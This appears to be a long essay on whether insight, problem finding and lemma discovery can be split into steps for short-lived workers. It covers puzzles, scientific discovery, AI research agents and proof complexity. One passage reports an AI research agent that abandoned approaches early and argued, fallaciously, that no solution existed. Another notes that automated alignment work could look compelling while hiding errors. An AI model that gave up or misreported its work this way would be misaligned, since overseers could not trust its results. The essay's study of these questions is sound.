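In the mutilated chessboard problem, two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. There are far too many arrangements to try them all, but the solver can prove that no covering exists by considering the colours of the squares. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would need 31 of each.

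Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied this puzzle in 1990 and treated the step from arrangements to colours as itself a search. In Chronicle and colleagues' summary of their account, solvers look for features that stay the same across their attempts. Whenever someone places 30 dominoes, the two squares left over are both of the surplus colour. A person who notices this after three or four failures has a strong hint about what to count. Kaplan and Simon also found that making the crucial feature more conspicuous made such a problem easier. Failed attempts are therefore useful for the cue they provide, even though no domino in them belongs to the answer.

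Chess experts need less of this. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports that they solved the puzzle more successfully than other people but had a weaker "aha" experience. So whether a step counts as an insight depends on the solver as well as the problem. A step that takes a novice an hour of exploration to find may be among the first an expert tries.

Solvers sometimes restructure a problem aloud. *Insight, interactivity and materiality* (Vallée-Tourangeau, 2014) quotes a participant in a study by Jessica Fleck and Robert Weisberg who had to arrange ten paper trees in five straight rows of four. Each arrangement the participant tried suggested the next. After trying two rows of five and then an X, the participant remarked that each tree would have to belong to more than one row, which was the decisive change in how the problem was represented. A triangle then gave three rows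 of four, and the participant finally thought of a star, which gives all five.

Vallée-Tourangeau thinks handling the trees was important. In the same study, 67 per cent of participants changed their representation on problems with objects they could move, but only 18 per cent did so on problems without them. The problems themselves also differed, so the objects may not have caused the difference. If he is right, though, workers who exchange only written messages should at least have somewhere to draw.

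### Is the restructuring the hard part?

To study how much computation insight takes, Wareham (2017) stated representational change theory as a precise problem in *The Roles of Internal Representation and Processing in Problem Solving Involving Insight*. The input describes a situation, the chunks in it, the rules for moving and the constraints. It also sets the maximum number of constraints the solver may relax (k_C), chunks it may break up (k_D) and moves it may make (k_S). The task is to reach the goal within those limits or report that this is impossible.

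Wareham proved that if P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe, no algorithm solves every case of this problem in polynomial time. Roughly, this means that the work eventually grows unmanageably as problems get bigger. This is true even if k_C and k_D are both zero, so that the solver cannot change her representation at all and only searches a single fixed space. Keeping the number of representational changes small does not make the problem tractable by itself, and neither does limiting any other single quantity he considered. The problem becomes manageable when several quantities are small together, for example the size of the situation and the numbers of chunks, constraints, rules and moves.

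This undermines the idea that restructuring must be the bottleneck. In Wareham's model, a solver with ten constraints has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of constraints to drop. If each resulting space could be searched quickly, she could go through all of them, or 1,024 workers could take one each. But these are worst-case results, which don't show how hard typical problems are. The model also only lets a solver remove constraints and split chunks listed in the input, so she can't add anything new, such as colours to an uncoloured board.

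### Ramanujan and the house numbers

The standard example of an insight that nobody could break into steps comes from the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. A friend read him a puzzle about a street of between 50 and 500 houses, numbered from 1 to n. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of every length. He explained that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, it came to him.

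Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher whom the essay *Intuition* quotes, calls such flashes the hard cases for factored cognition. Alex Zhu raises the same difficulty in *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*. He accepts that explicit verbal steps are enough to verify results like Ramanujan's, since later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. He doubts that such steps could have found them. (Whether an overseer could know everything that such a reasoner knows is a further question.)

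The house puzzle itself yields to explicit steps. The numbers to the left of x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to its right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting the two equal and tidying up gives

x² = n(n + 1)/2

Multiplying by 8 and adding 1 turns the right-hand side into a perfect square, (2n + 1)², so that

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1

Now write y for 2n + 1. The equation y² − 8x² = 1 belongs to a type called Pell's equation, which number theorists have understood for centuries. Its smallest positive solution is y = 3, x = 1, and each solution produces the next by the rule

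(y, x) → (3y + 8x, y + 3x)

This gives (3, 1), (17, 6), (99, 35), (577, 204) and (3363, 1189). The corresponding streets have 1, 8, 49, 288 and 1,681 houses, so the only one between 50 and 500 has n = 288 and x = 204.

The continued fraction comes from the same equation. If y² is almost exactly 8x², then y/x is very close to √8, and

√8 = 2 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + 1/(1 + 1/(4 + …))))

If you cut this off after successive terms, every second result is one of the solutions: 3/1, 17/6, 99/35, 577/204.

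Each change of representation shrinks the search. Someone who tries every house on every street of 50 to 500 houses has 124,025 pairs to test. If she uses x² = n(n + 1)/2, she only has to check whether n(n + 1)/2 is a perfect square for 451 values of n. If she uses Pell's equation, she only has to apply a rule three times. A tree of workers could therefore answer the friend's question by brute force, without insight. It could also find the general solution, provided that one worker thinks of completing the square and another recognises Pell's equation. Both steps are standard for anyone trained in number theory.

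That does not settle Zhu's question. The derivation is easy to write down partly because somebody has already built the theory it relies on, and many of Ramanujan's results were identities that no one had asked for. *Intuition* gives a more general reason for doubt. It argues that nearly all the steps of any thought are hidden from the thinker, so intuition is not a special kind of thinking. We use the word only when we cannot explain the result afterwards. Each person has a stock of mental operations that she can use but not take apart, and Ramanujan's included some extraordinary ones. People acquire these operations through talent and years of practice, so workers who last 15 minutes cannot add many. But they can start with a good stock if the person copied is already an expert.

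### Another process or another space

If insight is a different process from search, one that happens outside awareness and that no sequence of questions can bring about, then a tree would have to wait for one of its workers to have the right idea. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks review evidence that people cannot report some of the processes involved in insight, and quote Einstein's remark that he rarely thought in words. Having many workers might help. If each of 100 workers had an independent 4 per cent chance of solving the nine-dot puzzle, at least one would succeed about 98 per cent of the time, and anybody could check the drawing. But copies of one person would all see the same square and bring the same habits to it, so their chances would not be independent, and if one is stuck the other 99 may well be too.

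If insight is instead a search in a space of representations, parts of that search can be set as tasks, such as listing one's assumptions, dropping one and trying again, or comparing failures to find what they have in common. The puzzle experiments mostly support this view. Knoblich and colleagues could use the assumptions people had to drop to predict which equations would be hard, and a program with a few explicit rules gets stuck on the nine-dot problem about as often as people do. This is compatible with hidden processes, since people may be unable to report a search their brains have carried out. A group also would not have to follow Ramanujan's route to reach the same equation.

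On this view, premise 3 is often true but is less of a problem than it seems. Solvers often have to fail before they can see the structure, but they may need only a handful of attempts, and one person need not make all of them. The premise is a bigger problem when the change needed is not on any list the workers could go through. The puzzles cannot show how often that happens in research, because in each of them the experimenter knew the answer beforehand and a person could reach it within minutes using ideas she already had.

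## Finding and formulating the problem in science

Insight puzzles come with a question already set, but scientists often have to work out what to ask. Discovering or formulating the question to be solved is called problem finding. It produces a new goal, whereas restructuring changes how the solver sees the problem and leaves the goal the same. The tennis club secretary who counts eliminated players, for example, sees her problem in a new way, but her goal is still to play as few matches as possible.

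In the early 1930s, the biochemist Hans Krebs both worked on an existing problem and found a new one. He set out to learn how the liver makes urea, a question other biochemists had already asked. While testing substances on slices of liver, he noticed that a little ornithine, an amino acid, greatly increased the amount of urea the tissue made from ammonia. Why it did so was a new question, and answering it showed him how the liver makes urea. Problem finding can therefore happen in the middle of an inquiry as well as at the start. Someone who delegates a task to a tree of workers can give them the question about urea, but the workers would have to come up with the one about ornithine themselves.

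### Thirty-one art students

The best-known evidence that problem finding is a separate skill comes from a 1960s art school experiment by the psychologists Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi. According to the MIT Press Reader's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, written by a former student of one of the researchers, 31 students worked one at a time from a set of 27 objects, including grapes, an old book, a prism and a gearshift. Each student had an hour to pick some of the objects, arrange them on an empty table and draw them. About half chose quickly and began to draw. Others, according to Boing Boing's *A 1964 art school study predicted who would still be painting in 5 years*, were still rearranging after 50 minutes and finished in a panic.

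Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi scored the students' problem finding by their behavior, separately from the quality of their drawings. Before a student began to draw, they noted how many objects the student handled, how closely the student examined them and how unusual the chosen objects were. During the drawing, they noted how late the final composition appeared and how much changed along the way. Experts who did not know these scores rated the high scorers' drawings as more original.

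Five years after graduation, the researchers looked for the students again. Boing Boing reports that they found 27 of the 31, and that eight of the 11 lowest-ranked problem finders had given up art, while the top-ranked were still painting. HKU's *Problem finding in art*, a page from a Dutch arts university, reports that they found all 31 and that about half had given up art. If about half of the 27 had given up, that would include five or six of the other 16. If ranking were unrelated to giving up art, a split at least this lopsided would still occur roughly 4 to 8 per cent of the time, so the career result is suggestive but far from secure.

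Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi (1966), in *The Study of Creativity in Future Artists*, cautioned that all their subjects were art students at one school connected to a museum. Moore (1982) adapted the procedure for middle-school writers, who chose from 15 objects to write about. HKU counts his results as a replication, but he studied only 16 pupils, eight of whom teachers and tests had identified as creative. The drawing study also did not randomly assign some students to explore for longer, so students who cared more about art might have both explored more and stayed in the profession. And the students chose from objects that somebody else had supplied, which is much easier than finding a research question.

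### Searching for hypotheses and experiments

If problem finding follows rules, short-lived workers might be able to follow them too. Klahr and Dunbar (1988), in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, studied discovery with a programmable toy robot called BigTrak. People learned to program it and then had to find out what its "repeat" key did. If "repeat 2" follows five instructions, the robot repeats the last two instructions once. Most people first guess that it will repeat the whole program twice, which would add ten moves. To discover the correct rule, they have to switch from thinking of the number as a count of repetitions to thinking of it as picking out part of the program.

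Klahr and Dunbar describe scientific discovery as search in two linked spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. Klahr writes that each space has its own knowledge, moves and rules of thumb for narrowing the search. A hypothesis suggests which experiment to try next, and a surprising result suggests a new hypothesis. Some participants in their study thought of the correct rule and then tested it, while others ran experiments without a definite hypothesis until they saw a pattern.

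In a second study, ten adults had to state every hypothesis they could think of before they could run experiments. This resembles, on a small scale, the before-and-after comparison that would test premise 3. The adults who had not listed the correct rule discovered it only by generalising from their results. So for some people the decisive idea was missing at the start, as the premise claims. But the results that led them to it were short records of what they had typed and how the robot had moved, which one worker could easily pass to another.

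People can have the results and still miss the rule. In a related comparison, 95 per cent of adults found the rule, while 90 per cent of children failed. The children kept to their first way of thinking about the key and did not check new hypotheses against what they had already seen.

Scientists may also have to search more than the two spaces of hypotheses and experiments. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) adds a space of ways to represent data and a space of experimental paradigms, or types of experiment. In the BigTrak studies, the experimenters had settled both in advance, since everyone could see the robot move and the keypad allowed only certain programs, but a scientist may have to invent the instrument as well as the hypothesis.

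### KEKADA and surprise

Deepak Kulkarni and Herbert Simon wrote a program, KEKADA, to choose experiments the way Krebs had. They explain in *The processes of scientific discovery* that they could attempt this because the historian Frederic Holmes had reconstructed Krebs's work on urea in detail.

The program KEKADA attaches an expectation to each experiment. When a result falls outside the expected range, the program makes the surprise a new problem to investigate. Other rules then suggest ways to investigate it, such as finding out how widely the effect occurs, varying the conditions, or proposing a mechanism and testing it. In the urea case, the expectation is that ornithine will have no great effect, so the large increase in urea becomes a problem. The program tests whether related substances have the same effect and whether ornithine supplies the nitrogen in the urea. Ornithine can't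 be the source, because the urea contains far more nitrogen than the ornithine could supply. The remaining possibility is that ornithine acts as a catalyst, which the reaction uses and then regenerates.

Kulkarni and Simon judged that the program's route matched the evidence from Krebs's notebooks and interviews. In a later report, *Experimentation in Machine Discovery*, they described the program as able to carry out complex series of experiments on problems from the history of science.

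This shows that a rule can generate a good question that was not on the original list. A short-lived worker could apply the rule too, if the previous worker had written down what result to expect. But forming that expectation takes much of the expertise, because someone who knows no biochemistry would not find the effect of ornithine surprising. Kulkarni and Simon also wrote the rules already knowing what Krebs had found, and they gave the program its first problem. KEKADA is therefore better evidence that people can describe Krebs's strategy in explicit steps than that those steps would lead to a new discovery.

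### Constraints and questions

According to the encyclopedia entry *Scientific Discovery*, most philosophical discussion of discovery is about generating hypotheses to fit existing data. In *Scientific Discovery Reloaded* (2017), Emiliano Ippoliti credits the philosophers known as the "friends of discovery" with making the process of discovery a subject for rational study. One of them, Thomas Nickles, proposed that a problem consists of all the constraints on its solution, plus the demand to find one. For example, Krebs's explanation of ornithine had to account for the large effect of a small amount and the source of the nitrogen, and agree with what chemists knew about ornithine's structure. Each constraint rules out some answers, so a scientist can know a great deal about a problem without having the solution. This answers Meno much as Simon's test for solutions does.

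On this view, scientists can formulate a problem gradually. One can add a constraint to the list, another can notice that two constraints conflict, and the list remains after both scientists have left. But scientists sometimes succeed by giving up a constraint that everyone had accepted, and the list doesn't show which one to give up.

In his interrogative model, the logician Jaakko Hintikka describes inquiry as a game between an inquirer and a source of answers, such as a witness, a database or nature. At each turn, the inquirer can draw a logical conclusion from what she knows or ask a question. She may ask a question only after establishing what it presupposes. A detective, for example, has to establish that somebody took the money before asking who did. Each answer becomes a new premise and may allow further questions.

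Hintikka compared the rules of this game to those of chess, which define the legal moves but not the good ones. In his model, good strategy is largely a matter of choosing the right questions, which he thought was closely related to choosing the right steps in a proof. No algorithm can decide, for every set of premises in standard predicate logic, whether a given conclusion follows, so no mechanical strategy can be perfect. Many imperfect strategies are still useful, such as KEKADA's rule about surprises.

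### Ideas before and after the work

Language models now propose research questions, and people have tested how good those questions are. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) started from ideas collected for their earlier study, in which reviewers who did not know the source of each idea rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of human experts. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the model's ideas came from a system that looked up related papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

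Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the model's. They assigned the ideas at random within the topics each researcher preferred. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the central method. Other experts reviewed the results, again without knowing whether a person or the model had proposed each idea.

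| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, as proposed | Human ideas, carried out | Model ideas, as proposed | Model ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the projects were carried out, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. This shows that expert reviewers had overrated the model's ideas when they saw only the proposals. Reviewers had often assumed that a method would work, and once they had results they also noticed missing comparisons, poor metrics and heavy computing requirements. On most measures, a proposal's score was only weakly correlated with the finished project's score. The model's ideas also ended up with lower scores than the human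 ones, but with one data point per idea that difference could be due to chance, so the study doesn't establish that people had better ideas.

This is a problem for anyone who hopes to choose good subquestions by reading a list of candidates. Ranking thousands of ideas by how they look may even lead to worse choices, because it favours ideas that merely read well. The results are narrow, however. All the ideas were about ways to prompt language models, on seven set topics, and the system used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old.

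### Two rejected papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer systems on whole projects. The agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was whether people can break a language model's personality into separate traits and control them by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that, without being given the right answers, warns when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate on new data. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

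The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Both sets of authors said the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches, but they rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents ran into trouble after their first ideas. On the personality question, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. On the detector question, the agent considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours, using small tests. With 110 hours left before the original deadline, it started to argue that no detector of the required kind could exist. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents sent their drafts to automated reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents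 responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a different approach. They left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

The experiment covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own solutions. The agents had to submit a paper and could not just report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative results. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team already doubted that AI would soon improve itself explosively. The team repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same failures, although that agent did find real data to test its ideas on. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, whose AI research abilities the company had deliberately limited.

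### Problems that come with a score

A month later, automated researchers did much better on a different sort of task. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. People had chosen three to five benchmarks (standard, automatically scored tests) for each behaviour. Five agents at a time, also running Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour and checked its score.

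The score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any of them is zero. A method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an arithmetic mean of 60 per cent but a geometric mean of zero.

For all ten behaviours, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because they could learn from each attempt, while the researchers had to submit a finished idea. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the best of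 many noisy measurements tends to be too high.

In a second comparison, more relevant to problem finding, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so agents with a score to improve did not need a person to suggest what to try first. They did have plenty of help from the literature, though. On flattery, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, building on a published approach.

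OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's systems can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale systems up. Very little of the text the agents produce is high-level planning. That share is hard to interpret, because a good plan may take one paragraph while the code to carry it out takes ten thousand lines. It also reflects what researchers choose to delegate, which may be less than the agents could do. Still, over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

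### Missing questions or missing feedback

The experiments don't clearly support the conclusion that AI systems can solve problems people pose but cannot pose their own. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, people posed both questions and the agents still failed. In Chen and colleagues' study, people set the goal, but the agents worked out for themselves how to reach it.

Feedback explains this contrast better. Chen and colleagues' agents got a score after each short trial and could compare it with the scores for every earlier method. The automated reviewers in the other study could identify a weak paper, but their reviews didn't show the agent which abandoned approach to retry. Si and colleagues' findings also fit this explanation, since reviewers judged ideas quite differently once they had experimental results. Si and colleagues suggest feeding such results back to the idea generator, a step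 that *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* still lists as an open problem in October 2026.

Feedback can also be wrong, and more rounds of the same feedback would not fix that. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated work could look compelling while containing critical errors that neither people nor agents notice.

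But lack of feedback and lack of a well-formulated problem are partly the same thing, because formulating a problem includes deciding what would count as progress. Someone had to decide which tests would represent deception or flattery, and the choice mattered because when Chen and colleagues' agents worked on a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark. In the detector project, the agents had to choose the data for testing their own ideas, and they chose badly.

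Poor feedback also can't explain everything that went wrong there, because the agents had largely accurate criticism and enough money and time to go back to exploring. Like the children with BigTrak, they had evidence against their approach and did not use it to find a new one.

The detector question could be used to separate the explanations. Researchers could assemble a hidden collection of real changes in data, record which ones made the model less accurate, and give the agents a score after each attempt. If the same agents then built a good detector in six days, they would have mainly lacked feedback, which a person could perhaps supply by formulating the test once. If they still gave up after their first few ideas, the difficulty would be choosing the next subquestion, even with a precise goal. To measure problem finding itself, researchers could ask the agents to design the test and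 see whether detectors that score well on it also work on data from elsewhere.

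## Why short proofs need lemmas and definitions absent from the theorem

Someone trying to prove a formal theorem has a precise goal and a mechanical test for success, both of which the agents in the detector project lacked. She may still need intermediate statements that don't appear in the theorem. Logicians have worked out how much such statements can shorten a proof, and their results are the most exact support for the claim that a problem's parts cannot be identified from its statement.

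### The cut rule

In logic, using a lemma is known as a cut. If assumptions Γ prove A, and A together with further assumptions Δ proves C, then Γ and Δ together prove C. With ⊢ for "proves":

from Γ ⊢ A and Δ, A ⊢ C, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ C

The lemma A does not appear in the last line, so anyone working backwards from that line has to guess A, which could be any formula.

The other rules of the sequent calculus, a standard system for writing out proofs, leave far fewer choices. To prove "P and Q", she can prove P and then prove Q. To use the assumption "P or Q", she can show that the conclusion follows from P and also from Q. Because these rules only take apart formulas that are already there, a proof without cuts has the subformula property, which means that every formula in it is a piece of the theorem or its assumptions, apart from the values that replace variables. Choosing those values can be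 hard, but she never has to think of a new kind of statement.

Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that every theorem provable in this system also has a cut-free proof. In principle, then, a searcher can prove any provable theorem just by breaking it into parts, and a tree with unlimited workers would never need a lemma.

Removing the lemmas from a proof can make it much longer. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) describes eliminating a cut as copying the lemma's proof into every place that uses the lemma. Suppose a theorem uses a lemma twice, that lemma uses another twice, and so on for ten levels. Once the cuts are eliminated, the last lemma's proof appears 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times.

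Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed around 1980 that the growth can be enormously worse than this. *The Epsilon Calculus and Herbrand Complexity* points out that these theorems have no short cut-free proofs, so a better elimination procedure would not prevent the growth.

Buss (2012), in *Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination*, gives a version of the argument. Let I be a property of numbers with two axioms: I(0) is true, and whenever I(x) is true, so is I(x + 1). The theorem is that I(N) is true, where N is a huge number. A cut-free proof has to apply the second axiom at every number below N. If it skipped the step from 9 to 10, I could be true only of the numbers up to 9 without contradicting anything in the proof.

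A lemma allows bigger steps. Let J(x) mean that you can go up by 2ˣ from any number with property I and reach another one:

J(x): for every y, if I(y), then I(y + 2ˣ)

Suppose the axioms are I(0) and that I(x) implies I(x + 1) for every x. A direct proof of I(65,536) takes 65,536 steps. A shorter proof defines J(x) to mean that you can go up by 2ˣ from any number with property I. J(0) is the second axiom, and J(x) implies J(x + 1) because two jumps of 2ˣ make one jump of 2ˣ⁺¹. Sixteen applications of this fact give J(16) and therefore I(65,536). Like I, J holds at 0 and passes from each number to the next, so the method works again. If K(x) means that you can go up by 2ˣ from any number with property J, four steps give K(4), and K(4) gives J(16). Each further level adds another exponential. These shorter proofs use J and K, although the theorem mentions neither.

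Let tower(k, n) be a stack of k twos with n on top, so tower(3, 1) = 16. In general, if the longest chain of steps in a proof has length h and its most complicated lemma has d layers of nested logical symbols, then a cut-free proof exists with at most tower(d + 1, h) steps. Buss found theorems for which every cut-free proof needs at least tower(d − c, 0) steps, where c is a small constant. No tower of fixed height bounds this growth for all theorems, so logicians call it non-elementary.

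### Boolos's curious inference

The logician George Boolos looked for examples that people could actually read. Boolos (1984), in *Don't eliminate cut*, gave an inference that takes a few pages to prove with lemmas but has no cut-free proof small enough to fit in the physical universe. His later paper *A Curious Inference* (1987) has just five premises. Written with ordinary numbers, they are:

1. f(n, 1) = 2
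2. f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
3. f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
4. D(1)
5. If D(x), then D(x + 1)

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)). The function f grows extremely fast: f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a stack of x twos. The value of f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger. The obvious proof applies premise 5 repeatedly until it reaches f(5, 5).

The short proof starts with three definitions. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and contains x + 1 whenever it contains x. N is the collection of things that belong to every inductive set. Row n is good if f(n, y) is in N for every y in N. Premises 1 and 2 imply that row 1 is good. Premises 1 and 3 imply the lemma that row n + 1 is good if row n is, because f(n + 1, y + 1) comes from applying row n to something already in N. Using this lemma four times shows that row 5 is good, so f(5, 5) is in N. By premises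 4 and 5, the things with property D form an inductive set, so f(5, 5) has property D.

*Some more curious inferences* (Ketland, 2005) notes that the proof in Boolos's 1987 example fits on one page. The proof is second-order, meaning that it generalises about sets or properties as well as individual objects. Boolos estimated that a proof in a standard first-order textbook system, which can generalise only about individual objects, would need at least f(4, 4) symbols. Such a system allows lemmas, but according to *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026), the lemma that would help here generalises about properties and so can't be stated in first-order logic. The example therefore shows the value of a richer language as much as the value of lemmas.

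In *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the short proof a computer could find. The higher-order theorem provers they used could not solve the problem without help. The researchers then supplied two definitions by hand, one of an inductive set and one of the statement that f(x, y) belongs to every such set. With these definitions, three provers succeeded, the quickest in 13.8 seconds. When the researchers combined the two definitions into one, that prover took 0.3 seconds. The provers found all the lemmas themselves, which surprised the researchers.

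The definition was the missing part, but Benzmüller and colleagues suggest that a program could routinely try such definitions whenever a problem builds up a function step by step, as premises 1 to 3 do. They had not yet tested this. If it works, the theorem would contain a clue to the definition, even though the definition itself doesn't appear there.

### New variables for pigeons

New definitions can also shorten proofs in propositional logic, which has only simple statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, which says that if n pigeons share n − 1 holes, two of them are in the same hole. Here p(i, j) means "pigeon i is in hole j". We prove the principle by assuming that every pigeon has a hole and no hole has two pigeons, and deriving a contradiction.

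Resolution, a method many automated provers use, has one rule, which derives "A or B" from "x or A" and "not x or B". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution needs exponentially many steps to prove the pigeonhole principle, at least 2^(cn) for some constant c above zero (*The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege*, 2026). The trivial proofs have about 2ⁿ steps, and *P ≠ NP, propositional proof complexity, and resolution lower bounds* describes them as almost the best possible.

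Stephen Cook found short proofs by allowing extension variables, which are new names for combinations of old statements. For the first n − 1 pigeons and the first n − 2 holes, define

q(i, j) = p(i, j) or (p(i, n − 1) and p(n, j))

We remove the last pigeon and the last hole. If one of the remaining pigeons was in that hole, we move it to the hole the last pigeon left.

The new arrangement satisfies the same two conditions as the old one:

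- **Every remaining pigeon has a hole.** Pigeon i either was in one of the first n − 2 holes and stays there, or was in hole n − 1. In the second case, pigeon n must have been somewhere else, and pigeon i takes its place.
- **No two of them share a hole.** If pigeons i and k both end up in hole j, either both were there already, or one was there with pigeon n, or both came from hole n − 1. The original conditions rule out all three.

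A problem with n pigeons has become the same problem with n − 1. Repeating the step leads to two pigeons and one hole, an immediate contradiction. According to *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022), each step takes on the order of n³ clauses, so the whole proof takes on the order of n⁴. For 100 pigeons, n⁴ is 100 million, whereas 2ⁿ has 31 digits.

The definition of q is hard to find by enumeration, even though it uses only statements from the original problem. With just three pigeons and two holes, there are six statements p(i, j) and 2⁶⁴ logically different ways to combine them, or about 18 billion billion. A mathematician would probably try removing one pigeon and one hole instead, since reducing a problem to a smaller case is a standard technique. She would then notice that this can leave a pigeon without a hole, and that there is a free hole for it.

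A short proof is also possible without q. *The Cook-Reckhow definition* (2019) describes Buss's polynomial-length proof in Frege systems, which are ordinary textbook systems for propositional logic and have no extension variables. Buss's proof uses counting instead. Haken's bound therefore applies to the limited language of resolution, and adding either q or counting is enough to avoid it.

### Concepts that come from failed proofs

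The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought mathematicians often get their concepts by repairing proofs, much as q repairs the first attempt to remove a pigeon. In *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), an imaginary class discusses Leonhard Euler's formula for polyhedra, solids with flat faces:

V − E + F = 2

Here V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces. A cube has 8, 12 and 6, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

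The teacher presents a proof that goes back to Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Removing one face lowers V − E + F by one and lets the rest of the surface be stretched flat. Drawing diagonals until every face is a triangle doesn't change the total, because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. Taking away triangles one by one from the outside, in a suitable order, also preserves the total. For the last triangle the total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face gives 2.

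The students find solids for which the formula is false. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. The proof fails at the flattening step, because removing one face still leaves two separate surfaces. A large cube with a small cube in the middle of one face has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 11 faces, which gives 16 − 24 + 11 = 3. Here the proof fails at the step that draws diagonals, because the face under the small cube has become a ring, and a line from its inner edge to its outer edge does not divide it in two.

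The class turns the steps that failed into conditions instead of simply excluding these solids as monsters. The surface must stretch flat once a face is removed, and every diagonal must divide its face, which rules out ring-shaped faces. Lakatos called the concepts defined this way proof-generated concepts. Someone with only Euler's formula and a few familiar solids would have had little reason to define them.

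This supports premise 3, that structure appears only after exploration. But Lakatos tidied up more than a century of history to write the dialogue, and a single well-chosen case can't show how often concepts arise this way. The example is also fairly encouraging for people who want to share the work. "The hollow cube fails at the flattening step" is a short message, and someone who had not found the counterexample could use it to propose the new condition. But Lakatos's students all hear the entire discussion, so the dialogue doesn't test whether such messages would be enough.

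### Length and difficulty

These theorems compare the lengths of proofs, not the difficulty of finding them. A search without lemmas can't finish quickly if every cut-free proof is astronomically long. But the theorems don't show that J, N or q is hard to think of, and the hardness of finding short proofs is a separate question in complexity theory. A long proof can also be easy to find. The trivial pigeonhole proof takes a great deal of time but no ingenuity. A program can sometimes recover the lemmas from a long proof. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) gives an algorithm that turns certain cut-free proofs with more than 2ⁿ steps into proofs whose length grows in proportion to n, but it needs the long proof first.

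Most actual proofs are also far from the extreme cases. Aryal measured about 143,000 proofs in mathlib, a large human-written library for the proof checker Lean. Only 17 per cent of them contained an intermediate claim, and 74 per cent of those claims were used just once, so they organised the proof without shortening it. Storing every repeated part only once would halve the length of just 2.1 per cent of the proofs. Exceptions included proofs that had hundreds of nested claims and would grow by a factor of at least 2³⁰⁰ without them.

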